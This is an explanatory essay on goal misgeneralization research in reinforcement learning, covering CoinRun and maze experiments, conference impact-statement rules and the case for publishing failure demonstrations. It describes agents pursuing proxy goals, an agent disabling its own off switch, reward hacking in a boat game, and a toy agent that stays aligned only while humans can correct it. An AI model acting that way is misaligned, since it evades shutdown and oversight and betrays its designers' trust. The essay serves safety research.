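# Should researchers publish demonstrations of misaligned goals in simple reinforcement learning environments?

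## What the demonstrations are and what their authors said about publishing them

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an artificial agent keeps its skills in an unfamiliar situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In 2021, Koch, Langosco, Pfau, Le and Sharkey demonstrated it in agents they had trained on small games and mazes. One agent had earned its reward by reaching a coin at the end of each level, and it kept running to the end after the researchers moved the coin.

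The five researchers ended their paper with a short passage on the good and harm the work might do. They hoped that visible examples would make a catastrophic risk easier to grasp and lead others to study it. They also acknowledged that a better understanding of the failure might help someone cause it on purpose. Both points matter to anyone who finds this kind of failure and has to decide whether to publish a worked example, and in how much detail.

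### Agents, rewards and changed environments

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error in an environment, such as a game, maze or simulated room. At each step, the agent receives an observation, such as the current picture on a screen, and responds with an action. The environment then returns a reward, a number that the designer has arranged to be high when the agent does what the designer wants. The rule that links observations to actions is the agent's policy, and training gradually adjusts it to increase the total reward. The intended goal is what the designer meant the reward to make the agent pursue.

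Training cannot cover every possible situation, so researchers test the trained agent in environments that may differ systematically from the training environments. Such a difference is called a distribution shift.

An everyday example is a dog whose owner gives it a biscuit each time it lies on its bed when the doorbell rings. The bed always stands in the same corner of the kitchen. After some weeks the dog does this every time, but the goals "lie on the bed" and "go to the kitchen corner" would explain its behavior equally well. Then the owner moves the bed to the living room. When the bell rings, the dog goes to the kitchen corner and lies down on the bare tiles. It has lost none of its skill, since it still hears the bell, finds its way and lies down promptly, but it goes to the wrong place. The bed was the intended goal, and the corner was a proxy goal, which earned the same biscuits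 in training but no longer matched the intended goal once the bed had moved.

Suppose instead that the owner takes the dog and its bed to a friend's house with polished floors and a steep staircase, and the dog skids about and gives up. That is a capability failure, because the dog no longer acts competently towards either goal. In reward misspecification, the owner rewards the wrong thing. If the owner gives the dog a biscuit every time a paw touches the bed, the dog may spend the evening stepping on and off it. This unwanted behaviour occurs in the familiar kitchen, without any change of surroundings. The reward in the original story had no such flaw, which illustrates Koch and colleagues' point that even a perfectly specified reward does not prevent goal misgeneralization.

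| Outcome | Skill after the change | Reward in training | Reward after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | kept | high | high |
| Goal misgeneralization | kept | high | low |
| Capability failure | lost | high | low |
| Reward misspecification | kept | high, for unwanted behaviour | usually still high, for unwanted behaviour |

Goal misgeneralization and capability failure look identical in the two reward columns. To tell them apart, somebody has to watch what the agent does.

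Let J(π, R, D) be the average total reward that a policy π collects under the intended reward rule R in a set of environments D, and let J(π, R′, D) be the same average under a proxy rule R′. In the training environments, both are high and nearly equal, so training on the reward does not favor a policy that follows R over one that follows R′. In the test environments, J under R′ stays high while J under R falls, whereas in a capability failure both fall.

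Koch and colleagues compare this to a known difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Infinitely many reward rules may fit one record of behaviour in one environment. In their own case, the agent has too little information, because many rules fit the rewards it received in training. More varied training can leave fewer rules that fit, much as the owner could have moved the bed around the house from the start.

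The five researchers acknowledged that "goal" is a word borrowed from psychology when it is applied to a neural network. They used what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means describing a system as though it had aims because that description predicts its behaviour well. A goal in this sense summarises what the agent does across situations. It doesn't imply that the agent has an inner representation of a target or that it has wishes. The researchers left a formal definition to later work.

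Goal misgeneralization has its own name because the agent keeps its skills. An agent that has lost its competence mostly achieves nothing, whereas in goal misgeneralization, as Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey stressed in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the agent applies its capabilities to the wrong objective. That was the 2021 paper's original title, and it called the phenomenon "objective robustness failure". A 2022 revision adopted the present term, which the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah had proposed. Theorists had already separated failures of competence from failures of aim by 2019, but the five researchers who wrote the paper claimed that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first explicit experimental demonstration.

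### Why machine-learning papers discuss their own impact

Much of the field's research appears at large annual conferences, whose submission rules shape what a paper contains. The 2020 *Call For Papers* for the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) required each paper to include a broader-impact statement on the work's ethical aspects and future societal consequences, good and bad. The statement did not count towards the eight-page content limit. The organisers could also reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific quality, and gave as examples work that reinforces unfair bias and work whose primary purpose is harm. *Navigating the Broader Impacts of AI Research* (Ashurst, Campbell and colleagues, 2020), which announced a workshop at that year's conference, attributed the new rules to growing concern about harmful research, some of which NeurIPS had published.

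NeurIPS required the statement for one year. In March 2021, *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) announced a list of questions for authors to answer about their own paper. NeurIPS (2021) said the checklist consolidated the previous year's effort; it covered social consequences as well as matters such as personal data and bias. According to Blodgett, Diakopoulos and colleagues (2022), the conference now encouraged an impact statement but did not require one, and asked only about negative effects. NeurIPS also assured authors that answering "no" or "not applicable" on the checklist was generally not a ground for rejection.

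NeurIPS no longer required a broader-impact section by June 2021, when Koch and colleagues posted the version of their paper discussed here. They still included one that covers both positive and negative impacts, as NeurIPS had required in 2020.

NeurIPS has largely kept its 2021 arrangement. For 2026 it requires the checklist and makes a broader impacts section optional, though authors should still consider possible harm and may discuss it anywhere in the paper, within the page limit. The conference's code of ethics goes further than the checklist on some points that matter for demonstrations of failure. Under the code, researchers whose work could open security vulnerabilities should take concrete steps to protect against them. Anyone who exposes a vulnerability in a system should follow its owner's disclosure procedure, and models with a high risk of misuse need safeguards on release.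 Researchers should also give enough information for others to reproduce their results. These duties can conflict when the result is a method for making something fail. The conflict is weaker for a game agent that the researchers trained themselves, since it has no outside owner to warn and no users to protect.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) has moved in the opposite direction. In its 2023 guidelines, ICML borrowed from the NeurIPS checklist and asked authors whether they had discussed negative social effects. For 2026 it requires a statement of broader impact in a separate section, outside the page limit, and the wording of this requirement is nearly the same as that of NeurIPS in 2020. Authors can easily satisfy it when the consequences are the familiar ones of advancing machine learning, because they may copy a ready-made two-sentence statement that singles out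 none of them. Reviewers can refer a paper to an ethics committee, which can comment on it but not reject it. The programme chairs can reject it in extreme cases. ICML exempts position papers because it expects them to explain their impact anyway.

An impact statement is a forecast by people with a stake in the work, written before the work has had time to do much good or harm. It is good evidence of what the authors expected and why, but not of whether they were right.

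### The statement of 2021, claim by claim

Koch and colleagues begin their seven-sentence passage by saying that they wanted to address a failure they found particularly concerning. The rest of the passage depends on their next claim, that highly capable agents acting on misaligned objectives could be catastrophic in the real world. They do not argue for this claim here. It concerns highly capable future systems, while the agents in their experiments could only move about a screen.

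The authors hoped to make the risk "more tangible" through concrete demonstrations in modern systems, but in relatively simple environments, and they expected this to spark research into the problem and its possible solutions. For that to happen, readers who see the failure must find the risk more real, and some of them, or others they influence, must then do research they would not otherwise have done.

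The authors conclude that research on objective robustness should have a "robustly beneficial impact in general" because it is important to give AI systems the right objectives. This claim is about the research area as a whole, and they do not separately defend releasing these particular demonstrations. A reader could agree with the claim and still ask whether a given example should be published with full instructions.

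In the last two sentences, the authors make an exception, writing that the expected benefit might not follow if a better understanding of such failures made it easier to induce them deliberately. They suggest one way this could happen, in which an adversary who wants the agent to do badly causes a distribution shift under which the agent's actual goal and the training objective diverge. In the dog example, the adversary would only have to move the bed. The authors qualify the concern with "might" and "perhaps", give no probability, and propose no precaution.

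A revised version of the paper appeared at ICML in 2022. Neither its main text nor the appendices of its preprint include a broader-impact section.

### What would have to be true

Taken apart, the statement yields four claims that evidence could support or undermine. Each needs evidence of its own kind.

Whether demonstrations make the risk more tangible depends largely on the reader. Koch and colleagues supposed that people who work on deep reinforcement learning might generally know that such failures were possible, but they found that discussion of the failure as a distinct problem was missing. For specialists, a demonstration may therefore turn a vague awareness into a definite topic without surprising them. A game character in the wrong corner is also far from a catastrophe. Koch and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation that their experiments establish that the failure exists and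 illustrate some causes, but do not prove that it will arise in problems of interest. They relied on argument for that. A reader could find the failure vivid without thinking catastrophe any more likely, and only evidence about what people came to believe can show whether the failure or the catastrophe became more tangible to them.

The expectation of further research is easier to check, because the authors listed what they wanted:

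- work on the factors that make the failure more or less likely;
- an account of which proxy goals agents tend to learn;
- experiments in environments more complex than their toy examples;
- a rigorous definition of an agent's behavioural goal, which might let researchers verify properties of a trained model by inspecting its internals.

One can look for later papers that did these things, but a list of them would not by itself show what difference publication made. The theoretical discussion was under way before 2021, and the five named a 2019 work on learned optimization as their main inspiration. Somebody else might have run similar experiments a year later.

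Whether publication makes misaligned behavior easier to induce also depends on what attackers could already do. To exploit goal misgeneralization, an attacker must be able to alter the agent's surroundings, must know or guess which proxy the agent has learned, and must gain something from what the agent then does. An attacker could learn a general method from a paper about game agents, which is to find two things that always occurred together in training and then separate them. But the paper would not show which proxy a delivery robot or a trading program has learned. Attackers also had other methods already. Koch and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers defeated agents with small changes to the input image, or with an opponent whose moves confused them. Publication is responsible only for the harm it adds to what such methods allowed. A careful tester would also want to find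 the changed environment that an attacker would look for, and to find it first.

The claim of a positive balance combines the others. If B is the expected benefit and H the expected harm, the net effect of publishing is

[B(published) − B(unpublished)] − [H(published) − H(unpublished)].

The second bracket measures an information hazard, a risk from spreading true information. Koch and colleagues put no number on any of the four terms, and it is hard to see how they could have. Most of the benefit they had in mind would come from preventing a catastrophe that may never happen, so no experiment will measure it directly. Whether the result is positive or negative may also depend on what is published. A verbal description, a video, the training code and the trained agent may each help researchers and adversaries in different proportions.

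## The game and maze experiments and what they can show

Koch and colleagues built their demonstrations on Procgen, a public set of arcade-style games in which a program generates new levels from random seeds. The agent sees only pixels. Because the levels vary so much, it cannot rely on a memorised sequence of moves and has to learn skills that carry over to new levels. The experiments depended on this, because an agent that played badly in unfamiliar levels could not have shown skill directed at the wrong goal.

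The researchers used the same kind of neural network throughout, with two outputs called the actor and the critic. The actor chooses each move, and the critic estimates how much reward is still to come from the current situation. The critic's estimates help to adjust the actor during training but are not used to choose moves during play. Unless they noted otherwise, the researchers trained each agent on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million time steps, which took about 30 hours on one V100, a graphics processor for data centres. Many university groups could afford that. The researchers also released their code, and others later retrained agents of the same kind or studied their internals.

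*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the 2022 ICML revision by Langosco, Koch and colleagues, kept the original experiments and added several measurements and a formal definition.

### CoinRun

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with new levels (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). A character starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles between them. Touching an obstacle or collecting the coin ends the level. The only reward is a fixed amount for collecting the coin.

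In every standard level, reaching the coin was the same as reaching the right-hand end. Koch and colleagues trained an agent on the ordinary game and changed only the test, placing the coin at a random spot the agent could reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. When it did collect the coin, it seemed to have bumped into it on the way.

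The researchers also checked an agent that they had not trained. Another group had published a CoinRun agent with tools for inspecting it. In *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post that presented the work, jbkjr (Koch's username) and Langosco (2021) reported that this agent behaved just like theirs in the modified game. This small check is useful because it makes the behavior less likely to be an accident of one training run.

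The conference slides for the 2022 revision show this failure alongside a capability failure in the same game. Moving the coin left the agent's perception and skills intact, but when the researchers changed the contrast of the image, they corrupted what the agent saw and its skills did not transfer.

Koch and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in 0%, 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of training levels, and tested them all with the coin always placed at random. They counted how often an agent missed the coin and went to the end, which is goal misgeneralization, and how often it died or got stuck before reaching either, which is a capability failure. Goal misgeneralization became rarer as the share of random coins rose. adamShimi, a commenter on the forum post, read the chart as showing that random coins in 2% of training levels cut goal misgeneralization to about a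 third.

The same commenter noticed that capability failures had become more frequent, so the agent did not always get the coin even when it avoided pursuing the wrong goal. The chart cannot establish why. He guessed that a few odd levels might be enough to teach the agent that running right doesn't always work, but too few for it to become good at anything more complicated.

The 2021 version described the agent's proxy goal as reaching the far right end of the level. The 2022 revision tested that description by making the end wall permeable. An agent aiming for the wall should stop there, but the agents passed through it every time they reached it (n = 114). "Keep moving right" therefore predicts the actor's behaviour better than "get to the end".

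The critic seems to have learned something else. In the run that jbkjr and Langosco plotted, its estimate of future reward rose far more when the right-hand wall came into view than it ever did when the coin appeared, and the 2022 revision reported that it was indifferent to the coin (n = 950). But in maps of which pixels influenced the estimate, the end wall had a large influence and the coin an occasional one, and the researchers concluded from the maps alone that the coin might still matter somewhat. Even so, the critic responded to the wall while the other half of the network moved the agent straight through it, so a single phrase such as "the agent's goal" can be a rough summary.

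### Mazes, keys and chests

The mazes required more setup than CoinRun did. In Procgen's standard maze, the agent earns its reward by reaching a piece of cheese placed at random. Following an idea from the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, Koch and colleagues trained an agent with the cheese always in the upper right corner, then tested it on the standard maze. They reported that it ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

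Later work complicates that description. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a maze agent from the same project that had been trained with the cheese anywhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork, and the agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances measured in each maze, they predicted whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy. Straight-line closeness to the cheese had an effect even after they accounted for the number of steps. They concluded that the agent pursued several goals depending on its surroundings. In some mazes it reached neither the cheese nor the corner.

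Training with five-by-five blocks is more varied than training with a single corner, so this result doesn't contradict the original observation. But it shows that a summary like "it ignores the cheese" can leave out a lot. In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger (2023) found something similar in another simple environment. Their agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and the choice between them was often inexplicable.

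In CoinRun and the cheese maze, the agent could follow either a position or a visible object, and it followed the position. Koch and colleagues wanted a case where position was not a cue, so they trained an agent to reach a yellow gem placed at random in a maze. They then tested it with a yellow star and a red gem, which made it choose by colour or by shape. It mostly chose by colour (89% in the 2022 revision, n = 102). Whether this is a failure depends on whether the designer wanted a machine that collects gems or one that collects yellow things.

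The fourth environment, Keys and Chests, came from a 2019 proposal by Matthew Barnett. The agent moves through a maze and picks up keys. If it reaches a chest while holding at least one key, the chest opens and uses up a key. The agent is rewarded only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and collecting all of them made sense. In the test the researchers reversed the proportions, which left half the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all of them before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display at the top of the screen.

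Apart from that last oddity, the agent lost little reward. The training setup discounts reward by 0.1% for each step of delay, so a detour of 50 steps takes about 5% off the value of a chest. The agent got the reward late but did not always lose it. adamShimi, again in the comments on the forum post, suggested that "collect all the keys, then open all the chests" might fit what he had read as well as the researchers' own description did, "collect as many keys as possible, while sometimes visiting chests". Both descriptions fit the behaviour the researchers reported in this maze, but they would give different predictions in some other maze.

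### A definition of the failure

To call an agent's behaviour goal misgeneralization, a researcher has to be able to say that the agent was pursuing a goal. The 2021 version relied on the intentional stance, which depends on a human observer's judgement. The 2022 revision replaced this with a calculation from work by Orseau, McGill and Legg on telling "agents" from "devices".

In this scheme an agent picks its moves because they lead to some goal, while a device follows a fixed table that assigns a move to each thing it can observe. Suppose somebody records a walk τ across a grid. For each possible goal R, one can work out how probable that walk would be for a walker heading to R who takes a random step with probability ε. Nobody knows ε, so the calculation averages over all its values:

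p_agt(τ | R) = ∫₀¹ p_ε(τ | R) dε.

Averaging again over all candidate goals, weighted equally, gives p_agt(τ), the probability of the walk if an agent produced it. The same procedure over all possible tables gives p_dev(τ), the probability if a device produced it. Under the 2022 definition, a policy has undergone goal misgeneralization when, in the test environments, its reward is low and p_agt is on average greater than p_dev.

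The devices in this calculation observe only whether the square directly ahead of them is empty, a wall, the start or the goal. They cannot tell whether a distant corner is above them or to their right, so they would need a lot of luck to walk directly to it from many different starting squares. An agent heading for the corner would do so routinely.

The researchers tested the calculation on four sets of simulated walks on a 20-by-20 grid. The last column of the table gives the verdict a sound definition should produce.

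| Simulated walk | Where the intended goal is | What the walker does | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar setting | The usual square | Takes the shortest path to it from a random start | Success |
| Goal misgeneralization | A random square | Takes the shortest path to the usual square | Low reward, better explained as an agent |
| Capability failure | The usual square | Moves at random for 50 steps, but follows the one route it knows if it happens to cross it | Low reward, better explained as a device |
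| Robust agent | A random square | Takes the shortest path to the new goal | Success |

The researchers wrote the rules that generated these walks, so they knew the right answers beforehand. They modelled the second row on their trained maze agents, but the walks did not come from a neural network. It is also easy to list every candidate goal on a grid, because each accessible square is one. For CoinRun, someone would have to write the list, and the permeable wall shows how easily a plausible entry can be wrong. The definition makes the concept precise but does not yet provide a way to detect it in larger systems.

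### Two conditions, and why they are not enough

The 2022 revision names two conditions that an environment must meet before this failure can occur. (The 2021 version had three, because it split the second into parts.)

The training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills. An agent trained on only a handful of CoinRun levels may memorise the jumps and then fall into the lava when anything in the level is moved, which is a capability failure.

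The experiment must also include a proxy goal, which the test then separates from the intended one. Reaching the right-hand end of the level is a proxy for getting the coin, and collecting a key is a looser proxy for opening a chest.

Both conditions are weak, as the researchers stressed. Almost any practical task calls for varied training, and complicated environments contain many things that tend to accompany reward. But the two conditions are not sufficient for misgeneralization, because an agent that could learn the proxy may learn the intended goal instead. If they were sufficient, agents would misgeneralize nearly everywhere. In CoinRun, when the coin was placed randomly in 2% of training levels, running right was still a very good proxy that led to the coin almost every time, yet the resulting agent pursued it much less often.

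What decides the matter is the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on one rule rather than another when both fit the training data. Following earlier theoretical work, Koch and colleagues listed circumstances that should favour a proxy:

- The proxy is simpler than the intended goal. They supposed that "move right" won in CoinRun because it is so simple as a pattern of actions.
- The intended reward comes rarely, while the proxy gives frequent signs of progress.
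- The intended reward is hard to predict directly and easy to predict from the proxy. A larger network may be less prone to the failure here, because it can model the intended reward better.

They did not design their experiments to measure how much each of these contributes. In the gem maze, for instance, they discovered the preference for colour afterwards, and a reader could not have confidently predicted it from the list.

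### DeepMind's agents

In October 2022, Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Goal Misgeneralization*, which extended the term from reinforcement learning to learned programs of any kind. They gave examples from several kinds of learning system and repeated the CoinRun experiment, with the same broad outcome.

*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, the laboratory's own summary by Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022), describes an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. In training, a second character, the expert, always visited the spheres in the correct order, so the agent could earn its reward by following it. After training, the researchers replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert from sphere to sphere, although it could observe that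 it was receiving negative reward.

The anti-expert example goes a step further than CoinRun, where an agent that runs past the coin gets no sign that anything is wrong. The agent following the anti-expert could see throughout that it was receiving negative reward. It kept following because following had always been rewarded in training, so it had never learned that negative reward is a reason to leave its partner. The example is a reason not to assume that a capable system will notice evidence of its mistake and correct itself. Because the researchers set up both the helpful expert and its misleading replacement, the example doesn't show how often a deployed system would meet such a partner.

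### How completely the agent ignored the coin

Both teams observed a CoinRun agent running past coins, but they differ on whether the coin influenced the agent at all. The 2022 revision compared how often its agent collected the coin with how often a player that ignored the coin would collect it anyway. The trained agent collected it more often, so by that comparison it did not ignore the coin entirely.

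Two other comparisons suggest the opposite. When Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, their agent earned almost the same reward as when the coin was visible. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) is mainly about a later repair, but it also reports a test of a retrained standard agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a crude baseline that moved right at random, sometimes jumping, collected it in 55.50%. The researchers attributed the difference of 3.63 percentage points to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

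How much the coin appears to matter depends largely on the baseline. A player that survives longer passes more coins, so a skilled agent will collect more of them than a clumsy one even if neither responds to coins. A fair test compares the agent with an equally skilled player that can't see the coin, and hiding the coin from the agent itself comes closest to that. The DeepMind comparison therefore deserves the most weight, although DeepMind trained its own agent, which may have differed from the 2021 team's. Armstrong and colleagues noted that their scores differed considerably from those in the 2022 revision, and that one of its authors had confirmed to them that the two papers used different baselines. The safest reading is that the coin had little or no influence on where these agents went.

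In Armstrong and colleagues' test, the agent collected the coin in 59% of levels, because coins often lay in its way. Someone who has only watched the videos may think it nearly always misses.

### What the design can establish

CoinRun shows very clearly that a trained agent can lose sight of its goal and remain competent. This one counterexample is enough to refute a sceptic who, before 2021, could have held that the two are always lost together and that the distinction between them matters only to philosophers. Jacob Hilton, commenting on the forum post, made detailed criticisms of its attempts to interpret the network, but he had no doubt that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level.

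The CoinRun agents were designed to differ only in the share of training levels with a randomly placed coin, and goal misgeneralization fell as that share rose. This is good evidence that the failure came from training with the coin always at the end of the level. The anti-expert on its own provides weaker evidence of a cause, because a single agent's failure could have several explanations.

CoinRun has another advantage over the mazes because its training levels came from an existing benchmark that its designers had built for a different purpose. Anyone who trained an agent on it and looked only at the scores would have seen excellent results from an agent that was effectively indifferent to the coin. In the cheese maze, by contrast, Koch and colleagues created the flaw themselves by fixing the cheese in a corner.

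If the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level, nothing in the agent's experience makes the coin the correct choice. Many readers object that it therefore seems unfair to call the other choice a mistake. Koch and colleagues anticipated this objection and accepted its premise. They wrote that it may seem unreasonable to expect the agent to pick out the coin, but "it is precisely this unidentifiability of the true reward" that makes the problem difficult. Even if the agent is not at fault, the designer has a machine that does the wrong thing, and had a flawless reward rule and high training scores as grounds for trusting it.

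The objection also doesn't cover every case. In Keys and Chests, keys alone never earned a reward, so the training reward did distinguish the two candidate goals. The agents that saw a few randomly placed coins also had some evidence about the coin, yet they still failed part of the time. The objection is strongest for the gem maze, where the researchers offered no correct answer.

If ambiguity in training is the problem, however, the importance of the demonstrations depends on how much ambiguity remains when people train useful systems, and a game in which two things coincide perfectly cannot show that. The researchers argued instead that complex environments contain many proxies. They pointed to human evolution, which favoured a taste for high-calorie food when food was scarce. People kept that taste when food became plentiful, and many became obese. The argument is plausible, but it isn't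 an experimental result. But their finding with 2% of coins placed at random suggests that a little variety can remove much of the ambiguity, at least where the designer already knows which two things to separate.

Readers also cannot estimate from these examples how often goal misgeneralization happens, because the researchers selected them. In the discussion under *More examples of goal misgeneralization*, a forum post about the DeepMind paper, a member of the team recalled trying "lots of other things" that were not good enough to include. One idea was that a language model trained to summarise news might invent facts when given essays without any. It sometimes did, but overall its behaviour seemed odd rather than a competent pursuit of a wrong goal. The video page for the DeepMind paper also describes its CoinRun clips as cherry-picked. This selection does not weaken the examples as evidence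 that goal misgeneralization can happen.

Estimating how common proxy goals are in useful systems would require a sample of systems that nobody had chosen for their failures, a way to recognise a proxy goal in each, and a specified set of test situations. The test situations matter because even a single CoinRun agent's failure rate depends on where the coins are. The agent collects most randomly placed coins by accident, but it would fail far more often if someone deliberately kept the coin off its path.

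## Reasons researchers have given for making demonstrations, and the objections

The people who called for demonstrations before 2021 mostly wanted to learn how networks acquire goals and to have something to show colleagues who found the whole problem speculative. Most were not trying to measure how common the failure was. An experiment can teach researchers a lot about how goals form and still do little to persuade those colleagues.

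### Proposals before 2021

DeepMind (2017) published a set of simple environments for testing the safety of learning agents and called such environments a necessary step towards understanding safety problems. In one of them, an agent could press a button that disabled its own off switch. The researchers tested two standard learning algorithms, and A2C learned to press the button while Rainbow went straight to the goal. Both performed poorly when the test environment differed from the training environment. The researchers called these results unsurprising, since neither algorithm was designed to solve such problems, but hoped that the failures would help people design agents that could. The failures can serve that purpose even if everyone expects them.

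Researchers began to give persuasion as a reason two years later, at first only as a side benefit. In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment*, Hubinger (2019) listed five experiments on whether the goal a network learns matches the goal it was trained on, which he called inner alignment. One would show an agent its own reward among its observations, then falsify the displayed number during the test to see whether the agent follows it. The experiment closest to CoinRun would train an agent where several simple objectives explain the reward equally well, then test it where those objectives favor different actions.

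Hubinger gave two reasons for this last experiment. Knowing which proxies networks tend to learn would show what form misalignment is likely to take and how training might prevent it. A clear demonstration could also help in "making the case for inner alignment being a real issue". He gave only research reasons for the other four proposals. He called the list mostly a "brain dump" and told readers to use any of the ideas without asking him.

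Later in September 2019 he wrote a second post about the experiment he most wanted to see, a definitive demonstration of the failure. He addressed it to people who knew machine learning but not the theory. He anticipated the objection that the agent's choice is unsurprising if training made two goals equivalent, and he thought a good part of the problem lay in that observation alone. But he wanted an environment natural enough to show that the failure was not confined to artificial cases, with proxies obvious enough for a researcher to tell which one the agent had learned. Meeting both requirements is hard because natural environments are full of proxies.

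Rohin Shah, who had drafted a similar proposal, replied in the comments that he too wanted an example that would convince machine-learning researchers. He therefore preferred something much more realistic, such as the open-ended building game Minecraft.

A few days after Hubinger's call, Matthew Barnett proposed the keys-and-chests maze as a minimal environment for a compelling demonstration. He predicted that an agent trained where keys were scarce would spend all its time collecting them once they became plentiful, and earn no reward. To test this, he suggested writing two agents by hand, one that collected keys as well as possible and one that opened chests as well as possible, and seeing which the trained agent resembled.

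The 2021 result was milder than he predicted, since the agent collected every key but usually went on to open the chests. Koch and colleagues do not report a comparison with the hand-written agents, which might have helped answer adamShimi's later question about whether the agent's goal was to collect keys or it merely did things in a wasteful order.

One reader of Barnett's proposal doubted that key-collecting would prove much about what happened inside the agent, but still wanted someone to run the experiment because "we would have a concrete agent to disagree about". This reason is modest but sound, because two people who draw opposite conclusions from the keys-and-chests agent can at least propose another maze to test who is right, as the researchers did when they made CoinRun's end wall permeable.

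Nearly two years passed before anyone carried out these proposals. The AI Safety Camp, a programme that brings people together for research projects, formed the team of five, and Hubinger and Shah advised it. When the results appeared, Shah wrote that he was glad the experiments had "finally been run" and singled out CoinRun as particularly clear. The idea was public, its originators had invited others to use it, and the experiments were cheap, so somebody else would probably have run and published them eventually. But the delay suggests that nobody else was about to.

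### The CoastRunners precedent

jbkjr and Langosco stated the team's aim more bluntly in the forum post than in the paper. They hoped to convince researchers in the wider field, especially those who study how systems cope with unfamiliar data, that the problem existed at all, and they conceded that it might already seem obvious to the forum's own readers. Their model was an earlier example called CoastRunners, which they credited with drawing attention to reward misspecification.

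Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described on OpenAI's blog an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Human players take the point of the game to be finishing the race, but the score comes from hitting targets along the course. The agent, trained on the score, found a place where it could circle and hit the same targets each time they reappeared, and it scored very well without ever finishing the race.

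Neel Nanda commented on the forum post that a major strength of the CoastRunners clip was "how easily shareable and funny it was". He asked for a similar clip from CoinRun, showing the agent for five to ten seconds in training and then for five to ten seconds in the test. He also complained that the researchers' folder of videos was hard to navigate.

His suggestion of paired clips points to a way in which goal misgeneralization is harder to show than the CoastRunners failure. Anyone who sees a boat going round in circles knows that it should be racing, but a viewer who sees a cartoon character run past a coin has to be told that getting the coin was the intended goal and that in training the coin was always at the end of the level. Otherwise, the character looks like a careless player. A single clip of the failure isn't enough because goal misgeneralization is a relation between two situations.

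The boat race did become a stock example. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) opens with an agent that collected reward at checkpoints instead of completing a race. The passage doesn't name the game, but the description fits. The paper uses the example to show that specifying a reward is hard even when the desired behaviour seems clear-cut. But the paper is about making agents safer, so this use shows that an example can become a common illustration among people who already accept the problem, whereas jbkjr and Langosco wanted to reach people who didn't.

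### Proof as an alternative

Researchers can also try to make a risk credible with a mathematical proof. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) does this for reward misspecification. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so once the limit is reached, increasing one attribute requires reducing others. The robot reduces the attributes its objective omits, and if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value.

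They then worked out when this is bound to be ruinous. Let U be the person's utility, and suppose that for every number u, the achievable states with U ≥ u form a closed and bounded set. Then for any u, however low, a robot that fully optimises an incomplete objective will bring U down to u or below if and only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Their worked example is a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Whichever two of these four attributes the designers put into the objective, the system eventually reduced total utility below its starting level.

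A theorem of this sort covers every objective that meets its conditions, which no number of experiments with game agents could do. But a sceptic can accept the proof and reject the model, for instance because people do not usually let a system optimise one fixed objective without limit. Nobody can deny that the CoinRun agent, a real trained network, behaved in this way, but its behaviour proves nothing about any other network. The forum writers of 2019 and 2021 wanted the video partly because they were addressing experimental researchers, who could dismiss a model's assumptions more easily than a video.

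### The treacherous agent in a grid world

In 2022 a programmer on the forum LessWrong proposed building small working versions of the AI systems that several theorists feared. The theorists had argued that a sufficiently capable system might behave as its trainers wished until it judged that they could no longer correct it, and then do something else. The programmer found this argument plausible but not obvious, and thought that debating it with a knowledgeable sceptic, such as a typical machine-learning researcher, was nearly hopeless, which limited the talent and effort going into the problem. The programmer wrote that speculation about a monster persuades nobody, but that one can at least discuss "a grainy photo of the bogey monster" with sceptics.

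The agent moved on a grid and started at the point (0, 0). It counted as aligned if it stayed near the diagonal line y = x and as capable if it reached a high value of y. The training penalty was

(distance from the diagonal)² − y,

so the agent did best by climbing while keeping close to the line. Training covered only the region up to y = 5. From y = 6 upwards, by the rules of the toy world, humans no longer had control.

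A baseline agent that looked one step ahead roughly followed the diagonal all the way to (10, 10). The second agent could plan up to 12 steps ahead. The programmer also gave it a perfect model of its world, including when humans could control it and how training would change its parameters. The agent had no access to the true penalty and used an estimate it had learned. It followed the diagonal closely until it was out of human control, then left the diagonal.

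The programmer afterwards found a bug. While planning, the agent had been able to change its own estimate of the penalty so that its existing behaviour looked better, and this made it more likely to go astray. With the bug fixed, the programmer ran the agent from 20 random starting points:

| Behaviour after the fix | Runs out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Followed the diagonal, then left it once out of control | 2 |
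| Mostly aligned | 6 |
| Almost fully aligned | 5 |
| Plainly misaligned, or never climbed far | 7 |

The behaviour the post was meant to demonstrate persisted in a tenth of the runs, and in a weaker form. To their credit, the programmer reported this in an edit to the same post, but a reader who had seen only the first picture would have thought the result was much stronger.

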